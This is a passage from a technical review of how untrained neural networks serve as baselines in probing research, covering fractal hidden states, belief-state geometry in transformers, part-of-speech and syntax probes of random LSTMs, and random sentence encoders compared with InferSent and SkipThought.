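This language separates learning from bias because shared endings predict poorly what comes next. The histories 124 and 224 both end in 24, but the next symbol must be 3 after the first and 4 after the second. The histories 124 and 113 have different endings, yet both require a 3 and then a new string. A network has to keep its states for the first pair apart and could usefully bring its states for the second pair together, but contraction tends to do the opposite. In longer strings, the symbol that determines the next one can be 19 positions back. Untrained networks did better than chance on this language partly because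 more than half of the strings have only two or four symbols.

The comparison also bears on Kolen's suggestion that training mainly adjusts the output mapping. A prediction machine replaces the trained output layer with one built from new counts, so any difference between the trained and untrained machines must come from the states. The fall from 0.68 to 0.51 shows that training had reorganised the states of this network. Training changed the states much less on the laser sequence.

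The experiments are limited in that both alphabets had only four symbols and Tiňo and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the best networks. Networks with four or eight units also could not consistently match the Markov model, even after training. A later review by Tiňo and colleagues points out that the choice of Markov baseline matters, because fixed-length models are often worse than variable-length ones. Christiansen and Chater had used fixed-length models, which makes it easier for a trained network to appear to have learned something.

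### Why untrained states form fractals

Contraction gives the untrained states a recognisable shape as well as clusters. Suppose a one-unit network follows the rule r(t) = r(t−1)/3 + 2x(t)/3, where x(t) is 0 for "a" and 1 for "b". Reading "a" moves any state between 0 and 1 into the left third of this interval, and reading "b" moves it into the right third, so the middle third stays empty. A second symbol repeats the pattern inside each third, which leaves four pieces of length 1/9. After n symbols, there are 2ⁿ pieces of length 1/3ⁿ. In the limit, the pieces form the Cantor set, a fractal in which each part is a small copy of the whole.

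In mathematical terms, a contracting network with one update per symbol is an iterated function system, a set of contractions applied in varying order. After an initial period, its states lie close to a single set K that satisfies

K = f₁(K) ∪ f₂(K) ∪ … ∪ f_A(K),

so K consists of a shrunken and possibly distorted copy of itself for each symbol. Kolen illustrated this with the Sierpinski triangle, which three such maps produce, each halving all distances. The copies within copies correspond to the nested clusters that shared endings produce.

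The box-counting dimension of a set describes how quickly the number of boxes needed to cover it grows as the boxes shrink. It is 1 for a line and 2 for a filled square, and fractals often have values in between. If the update for symbol s contracts distances by at least the factor C_s, Tiňo and colleagues give an upper bound γ on the dimension, which solves Σ C_s^γ = 1. When all the factors equal C, this becomes

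dimension ≤ log A / log(1/C).

The Cantor set reaches its bound of log 2/log 3, or 0.63, and the Sierpinski triangle reaches its bound of log 3/log 2, or 1.58.

The numerator is an entropy of the source. If any symbol can follow any other, there are Aⁿ strings of n symbols, and the logarithm of their number grows by log A with each added symbol. The denominator is the rate at which the network contracts. The 16-unit networks in the 2004 experiments contracted by a factor of about 0.58 before training, so with four symbols their states lay near a set of dimension 2.5 or less in a 16-dimensional space. This calculation does not depend on training or on how well the network predicts, so a fractal in the hidden states of a recurrent network is not by itself evidence of learning.

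### Belief states and their fractals

A more recent claim about fractals in hidden states concerns optimal prediction. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a model moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each move. An observer who knows the model but sees only its tokens can keep a belief state, which is a list of probabilities for the hidden states. If the belief state is the row vector η and the observer sees token x, Bayes' rule gives the new one as

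η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) 1),

where T(x) holds the probabilities of emitting x and moving between each pair of states, and 1 is a column of ones. With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state.

For a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens, the belief states form a fractal in this triangle. Shai and colleagues recorded the 64-dimensional activations of a trained transformer and fitted a linear probe to them, using linear regression with the correct belief states as labels. The probe's outputs reproduced the fractal.

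The belief states of Mess3 resemble the states of an untrained recurrent network. With the settings for the process listed in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025), the update rule gives hidden state 1 a probability of 0.85 after the token "a" and 0.075 after "b". If both histories continue with "a", the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.59, and after another "a" they are 0.99 and 0.93. Belief states move closer together when their histories share an ending, as states do in a contracting network. Both sets of states also come from applying one map per token.

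For short histories, the belief states are close to a weighted sum of the tokens. Changing the earlier of two tokens from "a" to "b" lowers the probability of state 1 by 0.38, 0.34 or 0.30, depending on whether the later token is "a", "b" or "c". If the tokens' effects were exactly additive, the three drops would be equal. Untrained networks with small weights compute something close to a weighted sum of recent inputs, so a linear probe should recover a rough version of the Mess3 fractal from their states.

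### Which controls did the belief-state experiments include?

Shai and colleagues repeated their regression at several points during training and found that the error fell and the fractal emerged gradually. They took this as evidence that neither the architecture nor the initial weights had produced it. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The shuffling test rules out that a regression can find a fractal in any high-dimensional data, but not that the architecture has an effect, because an untrained network also gives related inputs related states, and shuffling destroys that relation too.

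Their networks were transformers, which have no recurrent state that contracts at each token, so Kolen's argument does not apply to them directly. It does apply when the claim is extended to recurrent networks, an extension that Riechers, Elliott and Shai tested with an untrained control. They trained transformers, LSTMs, gated recurrent units (a simpler relative of the LSTM) and plain recurrent networks on Mess3 and three other processes. Each network had four layers and read sequences of eight tokens, and the recurrent networks had 64 units per layer. They then applied the same regression to networks with random initial weights.

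Riechers and colleagues report that the random networks fitted the belief states poorly for every architecture. On a process called the Bloch Walk, the error of the LSTM and the transformer fell by more than 80 per cent from initialisation, mostly within the first 20 to 40 training passes. For trained LSTMs and transformers, the similarities between pairs of belief states also matched the correct ones almost perfectly, with R² (the share of variance explained) between 0.99 and 1.00. This is good evidence that training produces the precise geometry, and it answers Kolen's objection better than a cluster diagram could.

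The control doesn't show how much of the geometry was there before training. An 80 per cent fall means that the untrained error was at least five times the trained one, but the untrained error could have been far below the error of always predicting the average belief state. All the experiments used a single random seed, so they don't show how much untrained networks vary.

The 2004 experiments suggest a further baseline, predicting the belief state from the last two or three tokens alone. Riechers and colleagues used a third-order Markov model for a different purpose. They found that the activations did not match that model's belief states better than those of the true process. This shows which set of belief states the network represents more accurately, but not how well the last few tokens alone predict the true process's belief states. On Mess3, they should predict them quite well.

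The choice of process matters here too, as it did with the laser and the recursive language. In Mess3, as in the laser sequence, recent tokens account for most of what an optimal predictor needs. Shai and colleagues also used a harder process called RRXOR, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. Distances between the transformer's representations matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore distinguished histories that have the same immediate prediction but different later ones. A nearly linear untrained network should do badly on RRXOR, because a linear probe cannot read from its states whether two symbols are equal. Riechers and colleagues tested recurrent networks on four processes, but did not include RRXOR.

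Researchers do not know the correct belief states for large language models, so they may rely on shape instead. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents and found 13 candidate clusters. Levinson warns that features can form such a shape without a point's position in it carrying any extra information about what comes next. The study therefore tested whether the position predicts better than any single feature does. This test and an intervention on the activations agreed in only one case.

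*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes controls that are trained. The researchers trained a transformer on text in which a hidden variable moved between eight states arranged in a ring. They trained one control on text without the variable and another on text in which it jumped to any other state at random. A difference between the main model and the second control would show an effect of the ring itself, because tracking the variable was equally useful to both. An untrained control cannot isolate this effect, since it lacks everything that training provides.

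## How well can word classes and syntax be read from an untrained LSTM?

With plenty of labelled data, a probe on an untrained LSTM can correctly identify the part of speech of about 94% of words, only three percentage points lower than a probe on a trained language model. Its accuracy fell sharply when it had few labels to learn from. Zhang and Bowman found this in 2018 while comparing ways of training LSTMs. The high accuracy surprised them, and untrained encoders soon became a standard baseline in probing research.

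### Four training objectives and an untrained encoder

Zhang and Bowman wanted to know which training objective teaches an LSTM the most syntax. A translation model turned English sentences into German, and they probed its English encoder. A language model predicted the next word, a skip-thought model generated the sentence after its input, and an autoencoder reproduced its input. Earlier comparisons had used different training texts for different objectives, so Zhang and Bowman drew all their text from the same news collections, in sets of 1 to 63 million sentences (at most 5 million for translation).

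The encoders were also all two-layer LSTMs with 500 units in each direction. The bidirectional language model consisted of two separately trained LSTMs, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. Zhang and Bowman drew the untrained encoder's weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1, as they did for every model before training, and set its biases to zero.

They probed for parts of speech and for supertags, which come from combinatory categorial grammar (CCG). A supertag describes what a word combines with to form a sentence. In "Soon she was running the office", the supertag of "running" is (S\NP)/NP, meaning it needs a noun phrase to its right and another to its left to make a sentence. If the sentence ended at "running", the supertag would be S\NP, because there would be no object. Once every word in a sentence has a supertag, few parses are possible. The data contain 1,327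 supertags, compared with 45 part-of-speech tags.

### Scores with many labels and with few

Zhang and Bowman trained their probes on all the labelled sentences, on 10 per cent of them and on 1 per cent (about 400 sentences). The accuracies below are percentages for the best layer of each encoder. The language model is the bidirectional one trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task and share of probe data | Lexical baseline | Untrained LSTM | Language model |
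|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, 100% | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 to 79.1 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, 100% | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

For parts of speech with 1 per cent of the data, the lower untrained figure is for the first LSTM layer and the higher for the random word vectors beneath it.

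With all the data, the untrained encoder achieved 54 per cent of the language model's improvement over the lexical baseline on parts of speech, and 64 per cent on supertags. But the language model made only about half as many errors as the untrained encoder on both tasks, with error rates of 3.1 against 6.3 per cent on parts of speech and 6.9 against 14.6 per cent on supertags.

With 1 per cent of the data, the untrained encoder fell below the lexical baseline, while the language model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. About half of the resulting gap in parts of speech comes from the word vectors. A probe on the language model's word vectors alone scored 89.7 per cent, compared with 79.1 for random ones. Trained vectors place "office" near other nouns, so a probe can often tag a word that was never labelled in its training data. With random vectors, the probe has to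 learn each word separately, so it needs many labels to do well. Trained and random word vectors scored almost the same when Zhang and Bowman used all the data.

Here the untrained LSTM layer scored 4.6 points below its own random word vectors. The layer mixed in the neighbouring words, which gave the probe more combinations to learn from the same 400 sentences.

Training the encoder did not always help when the classifier had all its training data. An autoencoder trained on 63 million sentences could reproduce its input almost perfectly, but its best layer scored 91.7 per cent on parts of speech and 83.1 per cent on supertags, below the untrained encoder on both. Copying a sentence doesn't require grammatical categories. With 1 per cent of the classifier's data, though, the autoencoder beat the untrained encoder, and Zhang and Bowman concluded that it had learned some useful structure but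 little syntax.

### Does the probe memorise neighbouring words?

Zhang and Bowman suspect that the probe memorises combinations of neighbouring words. This would explain the drop with fewer labels, because a small training set contains few of the combinations that occur in the test set.

To test this, Zhang and Bowman trained probes to name the word a fixed number of steps before or after the current one, choosing from about 1,000 moderately common words. Probes on the untrained encoders were more accurate than probes on any trained encoder. They reasoned that if the language model's tagging probe also relied on the identities of neighbouring words, it should have been less accurate than the untrained encoder's, which had better access to those identities. It was more accurate, so training must have produced something more useful for tagging than a record of the neighbouring words.

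Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, questioned this conclusion. They repeated the test, with a vocabulary of 8,282 words, on ELMo, a widely used language model built from bidirectional LSTMs. Their probe identified each adjacent word correctly 44 per cent of the time from the first LSTM layer, compared with about 12 per cent from ELMo's word vectors alone. A trained encoder therefore also keeps much information about exact neighbours. Kunz and Kuhlmann proposed the "context-only hypothesis", that a probe uses only the identities of nearby words, and argued that a random LSTM baseline cannot rule it out. The trained encoder may simply compress the same context into a more convenient form, for example by recording that the previous word was some form of "be", which is nearly as useful for tagging "running" as the exact word.

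*Spying on your neighbors* (2020) gives some support to the idea of a convenient summary. Its probes did poorly at identifying a sentence's subject or verb from the vectors of other words, and the paper suggests that trained encoders store relevant features of the context more strongly than word identities. Kunz and Kuhlmann's objection is a good reason not to equate a high score with a representation of grammar. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that training made a difference, because an encoder that keeps the features relevant to tagging and drops others has learned something the random one lacks.

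The neighbour test shows that word identities are available in the untrained states, but not that the tagging probe memorises them, so it leaves a gap in the original explanation. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, tested memorisation more directly, though in BERT, a transformer, rather than an LSTM. They removed every test item that a probe could get right by remembering a word that had only one label in the training data. On Penn Treebank parts of speech, accuracy fell from about 97 to 84 per cent for trained BERT and from about 83 to 49 per cent for random BERT. The probe on the random network had depended much more on memorised words. By their count, however, the filter removed 97 per cent of the test words, so the filtered accuracies are based on a small and unusually hard remainder.

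*Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) similarly reports that random transformers score far below trained ones, though above the majority baseline. It warns that random models can be misleading controls because they rely on word identity.

### Why the first layer wins without training

Researchers often probe each layer of a network separately and treat the differences as a sign of how it organises language. In translation models, parts of speech are easier to read from the first LSTM layer than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in their untrained encoder, which scored 93.7 per cent in the first layer and 90.5 in the second. On supertags, the scores were 85.4 and 83.5. Stacking LSTMs can therefore produce this order even if training does nothing to put simple grammar in the lower layer.

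The neighbour test suggests how this happens. In both trained and untrained encoders, the first layer was better for identifying adjacent words, and the second tended to be better for more distant ones. When Zhang and Bowman stacked up to four untrained layers, the scores varied less with distance at each successive layer. The second layer's input already combines several words, so its states carry information about a wider stretch of the sentence. A word's tag depends mostly on the word itself and those beside it, and the first layer best preserves information about these words.

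In a random network, the second layer does worse than the first, so departures from this order are better evidence of learning. In the bidirectional language models, training made up for this disadvantage: the second layer matched the first on parts of speech and was slightly better on supertags in several cases.

Small differences between the layers of a trained model remain hard to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found that a linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy from ELMo's first layer and 96.6 from its second. When the probe had to memorise random tags instead, its accuracy was 71.2 per cent from the first layer and 65.2 from the second. The first layer's small lead on real tags may therefore reflect easier access to word identity. Kunz and Kuhlmann extend this argument to the common finding that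 lower layers suit word-level tasks and middle layers suit sentence-level ones. They suggest that each task does best at the layer where the words it needs are easiest to recover.

### A trained model that sees half the sentence

Zhang and Bowman also trained a left-to-right language model with 1,000 units. With all the probe data, it scored 84.9 per cent on supertags, just below the untrained bidirectional encoder's 85.4.

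The language model may still have learned something about syntax. When a forward-only model reaches "running", it hasn't read "the office", so its representation of the verb cannot reflect whether an object follows. The untrained bidirectional encoder has read both sides. Removing the words to the right lowered the language model's score by 8.2 points, slightly more than the 7.7 points by which the bidirectional language model outscored the untrained encoder. On parts of speech, which depend less on what follows, the forward-only model scored 95.4 per cent, still higher than the untrained encoder.

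The forward-only model also regained its lead on supertags when labels were scarce, with 82.3 per cent against 77.0 at a tenth of the data and 76.2 against about 61 at a hundredth. Measuring what its training added would require an untrained LSTM that also reads only from left to right, which Zhang and Bowman's tables do not include. Comparing a forward-only model with a bidirectional control confuses the effect of training with the effect of access to later words.

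### Random weights in tests of sentence structure

In 2019, two groups included random LSTMs in tests of syntax that go beyond labelling single words. Both kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Their gaps between trained and random encoders therefore exclude the effect of learned word vectors, which inflated Zhang and Bowman's gap at 1 per cent.

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether the distances between hidden states match distances in a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "Soon she was running the office", both "she" and "office" depend on "running", so they are two links apart in the tree although they are four words apart in the sentence. The probe learns a single matrix B such that, for the vectors h_i and h_j of any two words,

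|B(h_i − h_j)|² ≈ number of links between the words in the tree.

Hewitt and Manning then linked the words of each test sentence into the tree with the smallest total predicted distance and counted how many links were correct. They also trained a second probe to predict each word's depth in the parse tree and checked how often it identified the root, the word at the top.

| Representation | Correct links (%) | Correct root (%) |
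|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors alone | 26.8 | 54.3 |
| Distance-weighted average of word vectors | 51.7 | 54.3 |
| Random bidirectional LSTM | 59.8 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0 | 86.5 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 89.4 |

The random LSTM was the best of the baselines. It beat an average in which each word's weight halves with every step of distance, even though a word's influence on an untrained LSTM's state fades at a similar rate. One likely reason is that the average treats words on the left and right alike, while a bidirectional LSTM keeps them in separate parts of its state.

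Hewitt and Manning conclude that syntax trees are present in the geometry of ELMo and BERT "but not in baselines", but their results are less clear-cut. On one measure, the random LSTM closed 39 per cent of the gap between a simple chain linking adjacent words and ELMo's first layer. On another, the correlation between predicted and true distances, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the chain and 0.83 for ELMo. Its trees, however, were mostly chains of adjacent words with simple deviations, whereas ELMo's recovered many of the longer links. This supports Hewitt and Manning's view that training added hierarchical structure, though the random LSTM already had some of what the probe measures. Whether such probes detect abstract syntax at all is still in dispute. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) considers it unclear whether they rely on heuristic or statistical factors instead.

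In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) tested a wider range of tasks with a method they named edge probing. The probe takes the vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label, such as the grammatical relation between two words or whether two phrases refer to the same person. Citing Zhang and Bowman's result, they compared ELMo with a copy whose LSTM and projection weights were random orthonormal matrices, which have perpendicular rows or columns of length 1.

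Averaged over the edge-probing tasks, ELMo's word vectors had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 75.4, and the full model scored 84.4. The random copy clearly beat the word vectors, but the learned weights accounted for over 70 per cent of the full model's improvement over the word vectors. In Zhang and Bowman's experiments with all the labels, the learned weights accounted for 46 per cent of the improvement for parts of speech and 36 per cent for supertags. The two studies used different random weights, word vectors and probes, but the tasks probably matter too, since several edge-probing tasks concern meaning or relations between distant words.

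Tenney and colleagues also gave the probe a trained layer that combined each word vector with those of its immediate neighbours. This closed 72 per cent of the gap between the word vectors and the full model, so most of ELMo's advantage came from very local context. A random LSTM also holds information about adjacent words, but it closed less than 30 per cent of the gap. For these tasks, that information must evidently also be in a form the probe can use, which training can provide either in the encoder or in an extra layer of the probe.

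The gap between the encoders widened with the distance between words. In labelling grammatical relations, the full model scored only 7 points lower for words eight positions apart than for adjacent words. The random copy's score fell rapidly with distance, as one would expect of an encoder whose memory fades at a fixed rate regardless of sentence structure.

### Can random states support grammatical judgements?

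All these experiments train a probe on grammatical labels. In *Syntactic Learnability of Echo State Neural Language Models at Scale*, Ueda, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a readout on random recurrent states to predict the next word, using about 100 million words of text. They tested these language models on BLiMP, a collection of paired sentences that are nearly identical, with only one sentence in each pair being grammatical. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

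An echo state network with 1,024 units scored 56.2 per cent, and one with 65,536 units scored 60.5. A fully trained LSTM with only 512 units scored 67.8. The random states therefore supported some grammatical preferences without any grammatical labels, but having 128 times as many units did not make up for leaving the recurrent weights untrained. Ueda and colleagues emphasise that their largest network beat a GPT-2 transformer trained on the same text, which scored 58.7. This is weak evidence about the limits of transformers, because every model saw the text only once and OpenAI's own GPT-2, trained on far more data, scored 82.2.

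## How good are sentence vectors from untrained encoders?

On the standard tests of the late 2010s, sentence vectors from a random LSTM were nearly as useful to a classifier as those from a trained LSTM. Much of this performance came from the pre-trained word vectors that both encoders received. A random projection with no recurrence did as well on average as the random LSTM, whose clearest advantages were on properties such as word order and sentence length.

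### The claim that the architecture holds good priors

In 2017, Conneau and colleagues were looking for a sentence encoder whose vectors would suit many tasks. They trained bidirectional LSTMs with max pooling on natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The resulting encoder, later known as InferSent, gives each sentence a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each new task, they trained a linear probe (logistic regression) on the encoder's vectors. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, for encoders built on the same word vectors (called GloVe):

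| Task | Averaged word vectors | Untrained LSTM | Trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 78.7 | 77.5 | 81.1 |
| Sentiment of product reviews | 78.5 | 81.3 | 86.3 |
| Subjective or objective | 91.6 | 89.6 | 92.4 |
| Type of question | 83.6 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Entailment | 78.6 | 83.4 | 86.3 |

The untrained LSTM beat averaged word vectors on three of these tasks, but its vectors were also almost 14 times as long.

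The following year, Conneau and colleagues tested a smaller untrained LSTM, with 512 units per layer, on ten probing tasks. With max pooling, it beat averaged word vectors on nine of them. They concluded that the architecture must encode "priors that are intrinsically good for sentence representations". They suggested that a random recurrent matrix marks each word's position, which would help with tasks that depend on word order.

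Position could not explain the untrained LSTM's result on the odd-word task, because the changed word could occur anywhere in the sentence. The researchers replaced a noun or verb in half of the sentences, as in "I wanted to know if it was real or a spoonful", where the original had "ploy". They chose replacements that formed word pairs with their neighbours about as common as those the original word formed. The untrained LSTM detected altered sentences with 73.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 54.2 per cent for averaged word vectors. Conneau and colleagues took this as a sign of further architectural biases, though they saw no clear reason for the model's errors.

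Their results on practical tasks gave less support to the idea of good priors. Averaged word vectors beat the untrained LSTM on seven of eleven tasks, including sentiment and question type, and tied with it on another.

### Was the odd-word result an artefact of padding?

Wieting and Kiela reran the odd-word task in 2019. Their random LSTM scored 49.7 per cent, which is chance, and InferSent scored only 53.0. The choice of probe doesn't explain the difference from the 2018 results, because the 2018 encoder also scored 73.0 with logistic regression, the probe that Wieting and Kiela used.

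A more likely cause is padding. Software processes sentences in batches and adds zeros to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. Wieting and Kiela found that the published InferSent took its maximum over these zeros as well as the words. If all of a sentence's values in some dimension are negative, the maximum should be negative too, but padding makes it zero. Padded sentences therefore get vectors with many zeros.

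The evaluation software sorted sentences by length before making batches, and in several data sets the sentences affected by padding came mostly from one class. In the film reviews, padding changed the vectors of 23 per cent of the sentences, and 91 per cent of those were positive. In the product reviews, it changed 59 per cent, of which 82 per cent were positive. A classifier could therefore learn to associate the zeros with the positive class. When Wieting and Kiela changed the order of the sentences, InferSent's accuracy on film reviews fell from 81.6 to 79.9 per cent.

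The 2018 scores on the odd-word task fit the padding explanation well, though neither group linked the two. Seven of the eight LSTM encoders with max pooling scored between 73.2 and 73.6 per cent, whatever their training. The LSTM encoders that used the last hidden state, which padding zeros would not affect in this way, scored between 49.6 and 55.6. The two studies also used different word vectors and encoder sizes, so this isn't proof. But the odd-word score was the main evidence for a bias beyond word position, and it should carry little weight unless someone reproduces it with correct padding.

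### Random encoders with and without recurrence

To find out what recurrence contributes, Wieting and Kiela compared three random encoders, all built on GloVe vectors. The simplest was BOREP, which pools randomly projected word vectors e(1) to e(n):

h = pool(W e(1), …, W e(n)).

The random matrix W has 4,096 rows and 300 columns, with entries drawn uniformly between −1/√300 and 1/√300.

The second encoder was a random bidirectional LSTM with the same architecture as InferSent, except that Wieting and Kiela also tried average pooling. The third was a bidirectional echo state network, with the update

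h(i) = f(W_in e(i) + W_h h(i−1)),

where f either sets negative values to zero or leaves everything unchanged. Its designers rescale W_h to give the network the echo state property, so that its starting state stops mattering.

Wieting and Kiela tested these encoders on ten tasks. They retrained InferSent with GloVe vectors and corrected padding. They also included SkipThought, a recurrent encoder trained for about a month to generate the sentences before and after its input. The averages below combine accuracies with correlations multiplied by 100.

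| Encoder | Dimensions | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | 300 | 79.9 |
| BOREP | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Random LSTM | 4,096 | 81.8 |
| Echo state network | 4,096 | 82.7 |
| SkipThought | 4,800 | 82.4 |
| InferSent | 4,096 | 84.5 |

Wieting and Kiela report that InferSent beat the best random encoder by 1.7 points on average, while SkipThought scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder. They chose the best random encoder separately for each task, which makes random encoders look better than any single one would. They also considered the comparison with SkipThought somewhat unfair because SkipThought used older word vectors.

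InferSent and the random LSTM share an architecture and word vectors, so they give the closest comparison for the effect of training. InferSent scored 2.8 points higher, so training clearly helped. But the random LSTM did no better than BOREP on average. It was 3.9 points ahead on one test of sentence similarity and 2.3 points behind on question types. If the recurrent architecture has priors that are good for sentences in general, the random LSTM should have had an advantage over BOREP, a projection that ignores word order.

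### How width, word vectors and tuning affect the comparison

BOREP scores about 2 points higher than averaged word vectors, which shows how much a larger vector can help. Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019), in *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, found the same effect without random projections. They trained word vectors of various sizes on Wikipedia and averaged them over each sentence. Larger vectors scored higher, but the gains shrank as size increased. At equal size, two trained encoders, the Universal Sentence Encoder and Sent2Vec, had little or no advantage over these averages.

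At 24,576 dimensions, the echo state network averaged 83.9 in Wieting and Kiela's tests. InferSent, a trained encoder, averaged 83.4 when a random projection expanded its vectors to the same size. The echo state network scored higher mostly because the expansion lowered InferSent's correlation with human ratings of how closely two sentences are related, from 0.885 to 0.795. At its original size, InferSent still had the better average.

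The word vectors mattered more than training the encoder. When Wieting and Kiela replaced GloVe with random word vectors, the best score from BOREP or the random LSTM fell by an average of 5.4 points, nearly twice the gap between InferSent and the random LSTM. The loss was 8 to 9 points on film-review sentiment but only 0.9 on paraphrase detection. As with part-of-speech tags, random vectors give a classifier almost no help with words missing from its training data. But if a new word occurs in both sentences of a pair, it has the same vector in each, which helps show that the sentences are similar.

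Wieting and Kiela think the echo state network most likely beat the random LSTM because it was tuned more. For the LSTM, they tuned only the type of pooling. For the echo state network, they also searched over two activation functions and four values each for the spectral radius, the size of the input weights and the share of recurrent weights set to zero, which makes 128 combinations. They selected settings on validation data, and using a single setting for all the classification tasks gave similar results, so luck on particular test sets doesn't explain the good scores. But because the tuning was unequal, the ranking of the random encoders is weak evidence about their architectures.

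The scale of the random weights can matter much more:

| Distribution of weights | BOREP | Random LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, −1/√d to 1/√d | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Uniform, −0.1 to 0.1 | 81.6 | 80.8 |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 81.5 | 69.4 |

Here d is the width that sets the range, which for the LSTM is the number of hidden units. BOREP hardly changed, because multiplying all its weights by a constant only rescales the vectors. The LSTM's fall fits the threshold for chaos that Fioratti and colleagues found at a gain of about 2. With 2,048 units in each direction, the three distributions correspond to gains of about 0.6, 2.6 and 45. On one similarity test, the LSTM's correlation with human ratings was 0.72 at the lowest gain and 0.34 at the highest.

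### Comparing sentence vectors without a trained classifier

Conneau and colleagues also tested the vectors without a trained classifier, by correlating the cosine between two sentences' vectors with human ratings of how similar the sentences were. The correlation was 0.39 for the untrained LSTM, 0.54 for averaged GloVe vectors and 0.70 for the trained LSTM. When a classifier learned to judge relatedness from the vectors, however, the untrained LSTM did better than averaged vectors, with 0.86 against 0.80. Its vectors therefore contained information about relatedness that the cosine captured poorly.

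A low correlation on this test is not a reliable sign that an encoder has learned nothing, since SkipThought scored only 0.29 despite its long training. Eger and colleagues showed that the measure is also sensitive to scaling. They standardised each dimension to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then scaled each vector to length one. On another similarity benchmark, this raised the correlation for averaged GloVe vectors from 0.41 to 0.62 but left InferSent at 0.67, so the advantage of training shrank from 0.26 to 0.05. They did not test a random LSTM, whose poor cosine scores might also improve with the same correction.

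### Which properties survive in random sentence vectors?

The ten practical tasks draw on a mix of abilities, so Wieting and Kiela also ran the probing tasks from 2018. In the table, "swapped words" means detecting whether two adjacent words have changed places, and "clause order" means detecting whether the two halves of a sentence have. "Word content" means identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contains, and "sentence length" means classifying its length into one of six ranges.

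| Property | BOREP | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word content | 97.1 | 94.1 | 92.4 | 93.5 | 79.9 |
| Tense of main verb | 86.3 | 86.6 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 90.2 |
| Sentence length | 64.4 | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 79.9 |
| Swapped words | 49.8 | 55.2 | 62.9 | 57.3 | 69.4 |
| Clause order | 54.1 | 63.1 | 60.3 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Odd word | 49.5 | 49.7 | 49.7 | 53.0 | 54.5 |

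The word content and tense tasks require no knowledge of word order, and BOREP did about as well on them as InferSent. It had the best score on word content, where mixing in neighbouring words can only hurt. Training can make individual words even harder to identify from the vector, so an untrained encoder can beat a trained one. In the 2018 experiments by Conneau and colleagues, an LSTM's score on word content fell from 88.8 per cent before training to 58.3 after training on English–French translation, and to 17.5 after training to reproduce its input.

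The encoders differ more clearly on sentence length, swapped words and clause order. BOREP was at chance on swapped words and close to chance on clause order, as expected of an encoder that ignores word order. Both random recurrent encoders did better, which confirms that their states carry information about order that a linear probe can use.

The untrained encoders did not necessarily capture grammar. The echo state network beat InferSent at detecting swapped words, scoring 62.9 per cent, but a simple classifier that counts pairs of adjacent words had scored 63.8 per cent in the 2018 experiments. SkipThought's 69.4 per cent is better evidence of learning, although still far below the 98 per cent that Conneau and colleagues estimated for people.

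The odd-word task requires judging whether a word makes sense in its sentence. Every random encoder scored at chance and the trained encoders barely did better, while people scored 81.2 per cent.

Even on tasks that involve order, InferSent's lead over the random LSTM was small, at 2.1 points on swapped words and 2.7 on clause order. SkipThought led by 14.2 and 5.8. It was trained to produce whole sentences word by word, which may have made order more important than it was in InferSent's training on inference. The encoders also differed in their word vectors and type of recurrent unit, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

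Such knowledge did not help much on standard practical tasks, since InferSent beat SkipThought on most of them. Across more than 40 encoders, Conneau and colleagues found that word content was positively correlated with performance on every practical task. Eger and colleagues caution that this depends on the encoders compared. In another set of 11, practical performance had an average correlation of 0.04 with word content and 0.83 with sentence length. Superficial properties predicted performance in both sets, and Eger and colleagues called for harder tasks on which random projections would be less competitive.

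### Do other random architectures do better?

*Neural Language Priors* (Enguehard, Busbridge and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to architectures that build in other assumptions about language. A random convolution combines the vectors of three or four adjacent words. Random self-attention gives each word a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the words in the sentence. A tree LSTM combines words and phrases in the order given by a parse tree, with a separate forget gate for each of the two parts it joins.

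All the encoders used max pooling to produce 4,096-dimensional vectors. The results include Enguehard and colleagues' own versions of the earlier random encoders. The averages cover eight classification tasks.

| Random encoder | Average | Question type | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 82.8 | 89.2 | 76.9 |
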